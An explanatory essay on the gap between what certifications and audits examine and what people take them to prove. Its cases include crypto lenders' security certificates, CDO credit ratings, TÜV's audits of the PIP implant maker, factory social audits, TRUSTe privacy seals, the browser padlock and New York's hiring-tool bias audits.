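Some crypto companies have also advertised security certificates, which have even less to do with solvency. Celsius took cryptocurrency deposits, paid interest on them and made loans. In May 2021 it announced that it had earned ISO/IEC 27001 certification for information security (Celsius, 2021). The audit covered the security management system for "development and maintenance of its cloud-based platform". Celsius said the certificate showed its commitment to "keeping customer assets and data secure", and a co-founder, S. Daniel Leon, said customers "trust us with billions in crypto assets".

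Celsius froze withdrawals about a year later. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2022 with $167 million in cash, according to *Crypto lender Celsius files for bankruptcy a month after freezing customer withdrawals* (Kharif and Ossinger, 2022), which lists it among the companies brought down by a fall in crypto prices.

BlockFills, a Chicago trading and lending firm, used SOC 2 in much the same way. By April 2025 it was stating on its website that it "is SOC 2 Type II certified". In a press release reported in FF News' *BlockFills Achieves Highest Level of Data Security, Service Controls in Digital Assets*, its chief executive, Nick Hammer, said the firm believed in "the highest levels of security to protect our clients' assets and information".

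BlockFills stopped customers from withdrawing funds in February 2026 (Garcia, 2026, *Crypto lender BlockFills suspends withdrawals for clients*). It filed for bankruptcy in March, estimating its assets at $50 million to $100 million and its liabilities at $100 million to $500 million (The Block, 2026, *Crypto lender BlockFills files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy after weeks of turmoil*).

Both companies wrote about keeping customers' "assets" secure, which could mean protecting coins from thieves or making sure that customers get them back. Their certificates relate only to theft. A security auditor might test whether an intruder could empty a lender's wallets, but would have no reason to ask whether its borrowers can repay. Nexo, a rival lender, went further, saying that ISO/IEC 27001 guaranteed a standard of security that minimized "risks for all clients and investors".

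Neither Celsius nor BlockFills claimed that its certificate proved it was solvent, and there is no documented case of a depositor treating one as proof of solvency. Many depositors may never have heard of the certificates. BlockFills served institutions and professional traders, who could probably tell a security report from a balance sheet better than most. These cases show that companies invited a scope error, but not that customers made it.

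### Credit ratings and the timing of default

Many investors relied on credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A rating is a grade, but investors often treated a high one as a certificate of safety. Agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch grade bonds by how likely they are to default or by the expected loss to investors. If a bond has a 2 percent chance of default, and investors would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, the expected loss is 1.2 percent.

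Such a grade does not address market risk, the risk that the bond's price falls before the bond matures, or liquidity risk, the risk that a holder who needs cash cannot find a buyer at a reasonable price. These risks may not matter to an investor who can hold the bond to maturity, but a fund that has to sell early can lose heavily even if the issuer never misses a payment.

*Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) identified another omission from credit ratings, the state of the economy when a default occurs. Salmon's *Why Highly-Rated CDO Tranches are a Bad Bet* explains this with two AAA bonds that are equally unlikely to default. Bond X defaults more or less at random, and Bond Y only in an economic catastrophe. Although they have the same rating, Bond X is better because Bond Y defaults when its owner's other investments are failing too and money is hardest to replace.

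Before the crisis, banks produced large quantities of Bond Y. They pooled many loans or bonds and sold claims on the pool, called tranches, that absorbed losses in a fixed order. Coval and colleagues studied tranches tied to the debt of 125 US companies. Investors in the "7–10" tranche lost nothing until the pool had lost 7 percent of its value, and lost everything if the pool's losses reached 10 percent.

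An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a severe recession. In a recession 12 percent of companies default, and otherwise 1.8 percent do, so any one company's bond has about a 2 percent chance of default. Suppose also that a defaulted bond is worth nothing. A 7–10 tranche, which absorbs losses between 7 and 10 percent of a large pool of these bonds, is wiped out in a recession and is otherwise untouched, so it too has a 2 percent chance of default.

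The bond and the tranche would deserve the same rating. But in a recession an investor with 100 such bonds would lose about 12 of them, while an investor with 100 such tranches would lose them all.

Coval and colleagues argue that this made tranches attractive to sell. Many insurers and pension funds could buy only highly rated securities. If buyers judge a security by its rating, a bank can profit by selling them the least valuable security that qualifies, one that fails only in the worst conditions.

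Coval and colleagues used the prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index to estimate what the tranches should have paid. Some of these options pay out when the market falls, so their prices reflect how much investors charge for bearing losses in a crash. Using data from September 2004 to September 2007, they calculated each tranche's fair spread, the extra yearly return over a riskless investment. The fair spread was more than three times the actual spread for the 7–10 tranche and four times for the 10–15 tranche. They estimated that a buyer of an AAA tranche could have earned four to five times as much by taking comparable risks in the options market.

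The tranches paid about as much as ordinary company bonds with the same rating, which suggests that buyers used the rating to set the price. Coval and colleagues also allow that some buyers may have understood the risk but had to hold highly rated securities anyway. In that case, whoever wrote the rules those buyers had to follow made the mistake.

Other economists dispute that the tranches were overpriced. Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012), in *On the Relative Pricing of Long-Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*, used a different model of the same markets and found that it closely fit the pre-crisis prices of all the tranches. Coval and colleagues had assumed that companies could default only at the end of five years, and some of the estimates are sensitive to that assumption. If Collin-Dufresne and colleagues are right, investors as a group had taken the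 timing of defaults into account, even though the ratings had not. Two securities with the same rating can still fail at very different times, whichever side is right about how many investors were misled.

### Ratings that were simply wrong

Investors can misread ratings even when the agencies have made no mistake. In the invented example, the 2 percent estimate is correct for both the bond and the tranche, but an investor who assumes that the two are equally risky makes a scope error.

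If an agency gave a mortgage security an AAA rating because it underestimated how many homeowners would default, that would be a different failure. Ratings are supposed to measure default risk, so the agency would have failed at its own task, like an auditor who overlooks an unencrypted database. Better data and models could fix such a rating, but even a perfect estimate of default risk would not tell investors when to expect the losses.

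Both problems could have contributed to the losses of 2008. In *On the relative pricing of long maturity S&P 500 index options*, Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2010) note that an index of AAA-rated securities backed by home-equity loans fell below 60 percent during the crisis. Investors may have expected far more defaults than the ratings implied, or demanded a much larger discount for holding anything risky in a crisis. The fall in price alone does not show which mattered more. Coval and colleagues thought their argument also applied to mortgage securities, but they studied company debt and left open how much of the damage came from inaccurate ratings.

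## Did quality and labour audits show that products and buildings were safe?

The difference between certifying a company's management and certifying its products mattered to the women who received breast implants from Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. For more than seven years, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone that regulators had not approved for human use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and kept renewing its approval during the fraud.

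Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that PIP sold nearly a million implants with defective gel between 2001 and 2010. It reports about 30,000 affected women in France, more than 18,000 of whom had their implants removed, and tens of thousands abroad. PIP used approved gel in some implants and industrial gel in others, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having her implants removed.

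### What TÜV Rheinland examined

In the EU, a manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to show that it meets the legal requirements. For low-risk products the manufacturer can do this alone. For riskier ones, including breast implants, it must first hire a "notified body", a certifier that a national government has put forward for the task. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, list three duties that the EU's Medical Devices Directive gave these certifiers:

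- inspecting the manufacturer's quality system
- inspecting the design dossier, the file that describes the product
- checking from time to time that the manufacturer still follows the quality system

*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, gives the fullest account of what TÜV did for PIP. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times, most recently in December 2007. In March 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified the design of PIP's silicone implant. The design file named a gel made by Nusil.

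TÜV had therefore examined the product on paper and the system for making it, but had not tested the implants that left the factory. TÜV Rheinland says in its statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the rules required it "to verify the procedures implemented by the manufacturer, not to test the final products".

### How the industrial silicone escaped notice

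Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight assessments at PIP's factory between 1998 and 2008, and TÜV announced all of them in advance. Before each visit, PIP switched production to the approved silicone and hid all signs of the unapproved kind, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen* (2020), a ruling by Germany's highest civil court. PIP did the same before inspections by the French authorities. It also deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its computer records.

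But PIP did not alter its records of purchases from Nusil. The French criminal investigation found that these purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004. PIP made about 20,000 silicone implants that year, as many as in the previous three years.

TÜV's auditors were in the factory in November 2004, and they checked the purchasing department at audits between then and February 2009. TÜV staff told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. The Cour de cassation accepted that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. It added that the auditors could also have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

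TÜV argued that the comparison was difficult because an auditor would have had to separate the orders for one gel from those for many other materials, work out how many implants needed that gel, and allow for old stock and canceled orders. It said there was no reason to do this unless something already looked wrong. It cited an official French report that put the rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants at around 0.04 percent from 2002 to 2007, about average for the industry.

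Old stock is a poor explanation for the low purchases in 2004, when production was unusually high and purchases had already been falling for two years, though it could explain low purchases in an ordinary year. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, writing before the 2023 ruling, said that PIP had falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. If so, an auditor who checked the totals might have found nothing wrong. The court's finding that PIP did not falsify the Nusil records is more specific and comes from the criminal investigation.

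Anyone who believed that TÜV had tested the implants misunderstood the scope of its certification. TÜV's own mistake fell within that scope, because purchasing was part of the quality system it had agreed to inspect. A more careful audit of that system could have exposed the fraud about five years earlier.

### What people took the CE mark to mean

Journalists often described TÜV's work as a judgment about safety. Cyprus Mail (2021) described the implants as "certified as safe" by TÜV, and an Associated Press story published by Euronews, *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021), referred to "safety certificates". Medical Xpress (2018) quoted Patrice Spinosi, a lawyer for an association of some 600 Venezuelan women, who spoke of "those who certified the products going into their bodies". The reinsurer Gen Re commented that the CE mark suggests a thoroughly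 tested product, although many of the medical products that carry it have not been specifically tested.

There is much less evidence about what the patients believed. In its 2020 ruling, the Bundesgerichtshof wrote that nobody had argued, and nothing indicated, that the women chose their implants because of TÜV's certification. Patients could not see TÜV's part in the process. The court also said that the CE mark was not a special seal of quality that justified extra trust, since every implant needed one to be sold.

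The court was deciding a point of contract law and had not surveyed patients, but its description is believable. A woman choosing implants may never have looked for a CE mark and may have assumed that someone tests any device a surgeon is allowed to use. She would have been relying on the whole system of regulation, and would have been just as wrong about what it had checked.

### The Schmitt ruling

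Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

A German appeals court rejected the claim in 2014. It held that the certification procedure was meant to let the manufacturer sell its products, and that TÜV had not been acting in the patients' interests. Schmitt appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, which asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

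In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take "all the steps necessary" to fulfill its obligations, which include deciding whether the manufacturer can keep its certificate.

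The court disagreed with the German appeals court and held that notified bodies are involved in the procedure to protect the people who end up using the devices. Each country's law determines whether those people can claim damages from a careless notified body.

The ruling confirmed that a certifier could do everything the directive normally required without handling an implant. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how TÜV could have found evidence of the fraud, other than from public sources, if it had no duty to make unannounced visits. They think a certifier is very unlikely to detect a fraud like PIP's through announced visits, and that certification works largely because most companies are willing to follow the rules.

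Schmitt lost her case. In June 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof concluded that, on the facts she presented, TÜV neither knew nor should have known about PIP's fraud before she received her implants.

### The later rulings on TÜV's liability

German law has since become somewhat more favorable to patients. In the 2020 case, a health insurer sued TÜV to recover about €50,000 it had spent on new operations for 26 women. The lower courts had ruled that TÜV could not be liable to patients on any legal ground. The Bundesgerichtshof agreed that the women had no rights under TÜV's contract with PIP. But it held that the law on medical devices exists partly to protect patients, so a notified body that breaks it can owe them damages. It sent the case back to the appeals court in Nuremberg.

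The French courts reversed themselves several times on whether TÜV was responsible. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) ruled against TÜV, six years after clearing it in an earlier case. The court described its decision as the first by an appeals court to hold the company responsible.

| Date | French court | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable; about €3,000 each in interim damages | Verbruggen and van Leeuwen |
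| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeals court | Reversed the 2013 decision | Verbruggen and van Leeuwen |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable in a second case, with over 20,000 claimants | Verbruggen and van Leeuwen |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Ordered a new trial in the first case | Le Quotidien du Médecin |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeals court | TÜV liable in the second case | Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence |
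| May 2021 | Paris appeals court | TÜV partly liable in the first case, but not to women implanted before September 2006 | TÜV Rheinland |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the finding of fault in the second case; overturned the award of damages | Cour de cassation |

In its 2023 decision, the Cour de cassation ruled that the Aix court had contradicted itself. The Aix court had made TÜV liable for all the silicone implants that PIP sold with a CE mark between April 2001 and March 2010, but it had also found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at its audit in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent the question of damages to the appeals court in Lyon. On the same day, its *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023) also partly overturned the Paris judgment.

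The Cour de cassation considered the matter again in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in the lawyers' guide *Product Liability and Safety*, the court's position was that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, which could have revealed the defect.

The Cour d'appel (2021) in Paris set interim payments of €3,000 to €6,000 per patient. In early 2023, before the Cour de cassation's ruling, the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The average was €16,555.

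TÜV stresses that French criminal courts have found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, a finding that became final in 2018. This does not settle whether TÜV was also negligent.

The French and German courts applied the same EU rule to the same audits and reached different results. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen had expected this, because the result depends on what evidence each court has about the warning signs. The French court had the purchase records from a criminal investigation, while the German court had to rely on the evidence Schmitt had been able to present.

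### Rana Plaza

TÜV Rheinland also faced complaints about an audit in Bangladesh. In June 2012, its Indian subsidiary inspected Phantom Apparel, one of five garment factories in an eight-story building called Rana Plaza. The building collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,135 people according to Human Rights Watch and 1,138 according to OECD Watch, a network that tracks complaints against companies.

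The inspection was a "social audit", which looks at working conditions and the treatment of workers. A member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a group of mostly European retailers and brands, had commissioned it. *More for show than safety*, a page by ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organization that helped bring the complaints, describes how these audits work. The factory first fills in a questionnaire about itself. Auditors then walk through the site, interview managers and workers, and read the files. Their report goes into a database where other BSCI members can see the result. It normally stays valid for three years.

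After the collapse, TÜV said that it had used BSCI's tools and procedures, which did not cover fire and building safety. This is a reasonable description of a social audit. An auditor who checks wages and working hours may have no engineering training, and cannot judge from one tenant's floor whether an eight-story building is structurally sound.

The complainants pointed out, however, that TÜV's report called the building's construction quality good. ECCHR asks why the report included this statement if structural integrity was not part of TÜV's task. A brand's purchasing manager could reasonably have read the remark as a finding, and would have needed to know the limits of BSCI's method to realize that no engineering inspection supported it. BSCI's list of requirements did little to clarify those limits, since it included "workplace health and safety".

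An auditor can avoid this problem by commenting only on matters it examined, or by saying next to any other comment that it did not examine that matter. TÜV's later explanation did not help people who had read the report before the collapse.

The complaints also alleged failures within the scope of a social audit. ECCHR and its partners say that TÜV did not report child labor, forced overtime, discrimination against women or the absence of trade unions, and did not challenge the lack of a valid building permit. Checking for a permit takes no engineering knowledge, although it is less clear whether BSCI's procedure required this check.

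There is no documented case of a clothing brand relying on this report as proof that Rana Plaza was sound. ECCHR accuses companies more broadly of using certificates of safety and labor standards to avoid legal liability. Human Rights Watch says that concerned consumers rely on brands' claims that they monitor suppliers through credible social audits. Both organizations campaign for stricter rules, and neither measured what buyers or consumers thought the audits covered.

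In May 2016 the complainants took the case to the German government office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. They asked TÜV for compensation, including for survivors' psychological treatment. TÜV agreed to mediation, but the process ended in 2018 without a settlement. The office recommended industry-wide talks on making audit reports more transparent and on whether factory owners should pay for audits. It also raised concerns about auditors' technical expertise.

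### The fire at Ali Enterprises

Seven months before Rana Plaza collapsed, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks before the fire, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Unlike the audit at Rana Plaza, this one clearly covered the danger that killed the workers. SA8000 called for "a safe and healthy workplace environment" and effective steps to prevent accidents, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*.

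The campaign based its account on a Pakistani federal report into the fire. The factory had no fire alarms, its windows had grids, and the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. A wooden mezzanine, which the owners had built illegally, burned quickly and blocked the stairs. A buyer who took the SA8000 certificate as evidence of basic fire safety understood correctly what it covered, but the certificate was either wrong when it was issued or had become wrong by the time of the fire.

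The Italian company RINA issued the certificate without ever visiting the factory. It hired another firm, RI&CA, to carry out the audits in June and July 2012. The Clean Clothes Campaign says that RI&CA had no accreditation of its own for SA8000 work and approved an unusually high share of the Pakistani factories it audited. Survivors told The New York Times that managers had forced them to lie to auditors about their working conditions by threatening to fire them.

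RINA (2018) replied that the factory met the standard when it was audited, roughly two months before the fire. It said that photographs taken after the fire, and an analysis of what the company had done beforehand, appeared to show that conditions had changed substantially between the audit and the fire. In a March 2013 letter, RINA had said that pictures showed emergency exits and evacuation plans.

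If RINA is right, the certificate went out of date quickly. That could explain the locked exits, since someone can lock a door in a moment. It is a weaker explanation for the missing alarms and the mezzanine, because the owners would have had to remove the alarms and build the mezzanine over the summer. RINA has refused to release the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders cannot compare the auditors' notes with the federal findings.

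The standard may have been part of the problem. RINA says that the body that accredits SA8000 certifiers significantly revised the standard after the fire, "fire safety in particular". The accreditor also banned subcontractors from SA8000 audits in Pakistan. These changes could improve an audit that already covers fire safety, but they would not have helped at Rana Plaza, where the brands would have needed to send an engineer.

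### Are certified firms safer on average?

Disasters at certified factories attract attention, but counting them cannot show whether certified firms are more or less dangerous than others. Researchers need to compare large numbers of certified and uncertified workplaces to find out.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that did not. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters were also more likely to stay in business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Because ISO 9001 is not about workers' safety, one would expect better-organized production to have only a small effect on injuries.

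In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001. They combined records from large certification companies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others, and that certification then reduced the number of cases by about 20 percent.

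A manager deciding whether to adopt the standard should look only at the 20 percent, because the rest of the gap existed before certification. A customer choosing between suppliers can use the whole gap, since it doesn't matter to the customer whether suppliers became safer because of the standard or were already safer when they adopted it.

The contrast between ISO 9001 and OHSAS 18001 fits the idea that a certificate is most informative about what its auditors examined. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different companies, periods and measures of injury. Both covered US workplaces, where safety regulators and insurers also put pressure on employers, so the results may not carry over to Karachi or Dhaka.

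A buyer also can't learn much from the results about the risk of a collapse or a deadly fire, because injury statistics consist mostly of common accidents such as falls, cuts and strains. A factory could reduce these by a fifth even if its building were about to collapse.

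## What have privacy seals, browser padlocks and bias audits been taken to prove?

US workplaces that sought the OHSAS 18001 safety certificate were already safer than others before they earned it. But websites that bought a well-known privacy seal in the 2000s behaved worse on average than those without it.

### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed on registration and checkout pages to reassure visitors. A website paid up to $7,999 a year, disclosed what personal information it collected and how it used that information, and agreed to take part in TRUSTe's complaint process. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, according to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*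 (Edelman, 2009).

Benjamin Edelman, of Harvard Business School, examined whether visitors had good reason to trust a site more when it displayed TRUSTe's privacy seal. He took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider, and checked which were on TRUSTe's list of members.

Edelman judged the sites' behavior using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that sent robots to test websites. The robots entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages it received. They also installed the programs a site offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests.

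| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

The difference remained after Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. TRUSTe's members also tended to run complex sites, which gave the robots more chances to find a fault, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. Those with the seal still did significantly worse.

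### Why a lax seal attracts worse sites

Economists call this problem adverse selection. Bad drivers want more car insurance than good drivers do, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart ends up with too many bad ones. Similarly, a website's owners know whether they plan to sell visitors' email addresses, but a visitor does not.

A famous retailer gains little from a seal because its customers already trust it, while an unknown site with something to hide may gain a great deal. If both pay the same fee and face the same easy review, the unknown site has more reason to apply. The certifier also has little reason to reject it, since certifiers earn a fee for each approval and nothing for a rejection, as Edelman (2006) pointed out in a blog post.

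Edelman used probability to work out when a seal should raise a visitor's confidence. It should do so only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. In Edelman's data, about 1.7 of every 1,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 3.8 of every 1,000 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

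If visitors worked this out, they would ignore the seal and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggested that the seal survived because some visitors learn slowly or not at all. Respectable companies had founded TRUSTe hoping to avoid regulation, and their good name made the seal attractive to dubious sites that joined later. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, but 1.8 percent were in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006. These figures are approximate, because Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and assumed that their behavior had not changed.

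A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had stricter rules, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal, about 1 percent, were untrustworthy. Edelman took this as a sign that careful review works, which is plausible, but the sample is too small to show it. The difference from other sites was not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was that sealed sites were more likely to be untrustworthy. Careful review was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed the privacy program to new ones.

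### Did Edelman measure the right thing?

TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer. One member, Maxmoolah, promised "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages in a week. But Maxmoolah's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so this may not have broken TRUSTe's rules.

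Edelman deliberately used a broader measure than TRUSTe's rules because he thought users treated seals as "general indicators of good business practices". His results are therefore good evidence that the seal did not indicate good behavior in general, but much weaker evidence about whether members kept the promises in their privacy policies, which was closer to what TRUSTe had committed to checking.

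Edelman did not survey visitors about what they thought the seal meant, and the evidence that it influenced them is indirect. Hundreds of companies renewed it every year, and TRUSTe's marketing quoted a customer who credited the seal with "an increase in registrations". Yet TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

TRUSTe (2006) defended its process as rigorous in response to an early version of the study. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a useful tool but not an authority on privacy, and said SiteAdvisor sometimes rated sites too harshly. Harsh ratings would also have affected sites without the seal, so they could explain the difference between the two groups only if SiteAdvisor was especially harsh on the kinds of sites that bought seals. Edelman disclosed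 that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe also disputed some of Edelman's examples. It said that, of four sites he had named, two were no longer members and a third was on its list because of a database error. Removing all four from the count would make little difference to the result, since 46 of the remaining 920 sites with the seal, or 5 percent, would still be untrustworthy.

A reader commented under TRUSTe's reply that the company had long excused its members by pointing to the seal's scope. The reader quoted Bob Lewin, TRUSTe's chief executive at the time of a privacy complaint about the media company RealNetworks some seven years earlier. Lewin reportedly said the problem was "outside the scope of the current TRUSTe program" because RealNetworks had collected the data through its software, not its website. The reader could find no mention of this limit on TRUSTe's site.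 By the time of the comment, TRUSTe was launching a separate certification for downloadable software.

In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which had promised to recertify its members every year, had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its process, and the FTC made the order final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015).

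*Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) quotes the FTC: "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers." But neither of the FTC's charges against TRUSTe concerned how little the seal covered. Even if TRUSTe had carried out every annual review, a member could still have flooded its visitors with email and kept its seal.

### What the browser padlock guaranteed

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a site that used HTTPS, the standard method for encrypting web traffic. Before showing it, the browser checked that the site had a valid certificate for the domain name in the address bar. The padlock meant that nobody between the visitor and that domain could read or alter what they sent each other.

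The browser padlock showed that a connection was encrypted, not that the people running the domain were honest. To get the most basic certificate, an applicant only has to show control of the domain name, and many issuers charge nothing. A thief could register an address that looks like a bank's, obtain a certificate, and set up a fake login page with a genuine padlock. Encryption would protect a customer's password in transit, but the thief would still receive it.

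Phishing sites adopted HTTPS quickly. Less than 3 percent used it in 2016 and almost a quarter did a year later, according to a report from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing. APWG's later *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021), using counts by the security company PhishLabs, put the share at 84 percent in the last quarter of 2020, when 89 percent of phishing sites' certificates were of the basic kind. The share then leveled off, and was 82 percent in the second quarter of 2021 (APWG, 2021).

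Some of this growth came from the spread of encryption across the web rather than from a plan to exploit the padlock. By 2023, Google's Chrome browser was loading more than 99 percent of pages over HTTPS, according to *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*, a notice from HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team.

Edelman's test for seals also works for the padlock. If 99 percent of honest sites and 84 percent of phishing sites have a padlock, seeing one should raise a visitor's odds that a site is honest by only about 18 percent (0.99 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.18). A missing padlock would be much more informative, because it would be 16 times as common among phishing sites as among honest ones. This calculation is rough because the two percentages come from different years and the first counts page loads, not sites.

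### Google's research and the end of the padlock

Google redesigned its security icons in 2016 after a survey of 1,329 people, which Harris, Walker and colleagues (2016) describe in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, who worked at Google, later surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States for *It builds trust with the customers*.

At the end of the survey, participants saw the padlock and could choose more than one meaning for it from a list. Seventy percent chose the correct answer, that the connection to the website is secure. But 74 percent chose "the website is secure", and 51 percent thought it was safe to enter data on the site. Only 11 percent chose the correct answer alone.

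Google later cited the 11 percent figure as the share of people who understood the icon. That is a strict standard, because another 59 percent knew that the padlock had to do with the connection but also expected other protections. Some who ticked "the website is secure" may have meant little more than encryption. The 51 percent are a greater concern, since phishing sites work by getting visitors to enter data.

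The survey also tested whether the icon affected decisions. Participants saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral icon or no icon. Of those who saw the padlock, 74 percent said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53 percent of those who saw the neutral icon and 50 percent of those who saw no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging the shop, 88 percent of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75 percent of those who understood it.

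The survey respondents were answering questions about a picture, with no money at stake. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspected that people think about the icon less when they are really shopping, and even in the survey fewer than half of those shown the padlock mentioned it. *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* (Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence from behavior, through a phishing experiment on 266 people. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues report that more of the participants fell for the phishing when they saw signs of HTTPS.

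Chrome's developers removed the padlock in stages. In 2018 they announced that they would drop the word "Secure" beside it and mark unencrypted pages "not secure" (Chromium Blog, *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, 2018). In May 2023 they announced that a neutral icon would replace the padlock itself (Chromium Blog, *An Update on the Lock Icon*, 2023). People had taken the padlock to mean that a site was safe, and the developers wrote that "this misunderstanding is not harmless" because nearly all phishing sites displayed the padlock too. According to Search Engine Journal, they added that the FBI and many other organizations had warned the public about this.

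Nothing was wrong with the encryption. Google could have kept trying to explain the padlock, although most people still misread it after one redesign. But the survey suggests that removing it could put some customers off honest shops. Among participants who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share willing to order rose by about 60 percentage points, to 78 percent, when they saw Chrome's page of written details about the connection.

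### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a "bias audit" of some software that employers use to sort job applicants. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The city's rule, set out in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), tells the auditor what to calculate. The first number is each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then compares the groups:

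impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the department's examples, 1,390 men apply and the tool selects 667, a rate of 48 percent. It selects 555 of 1,181 women, or 47 percent. Men have the higher rate, so their ratio is 1.00, and the ratio for women is 47 ÷ 48, or about 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women. In the same example, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84 compared with white applicants.

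Small groups can make the ratios unstable. The lowest ratio in the example is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but they must explain why and still report the group's numbers.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of all applicants. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scores. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but the highest tenth of scores all belong to men. The ratio of the women's share to the men's would be 1.00, but an employer that interviewed only the top tenth would interview no women.

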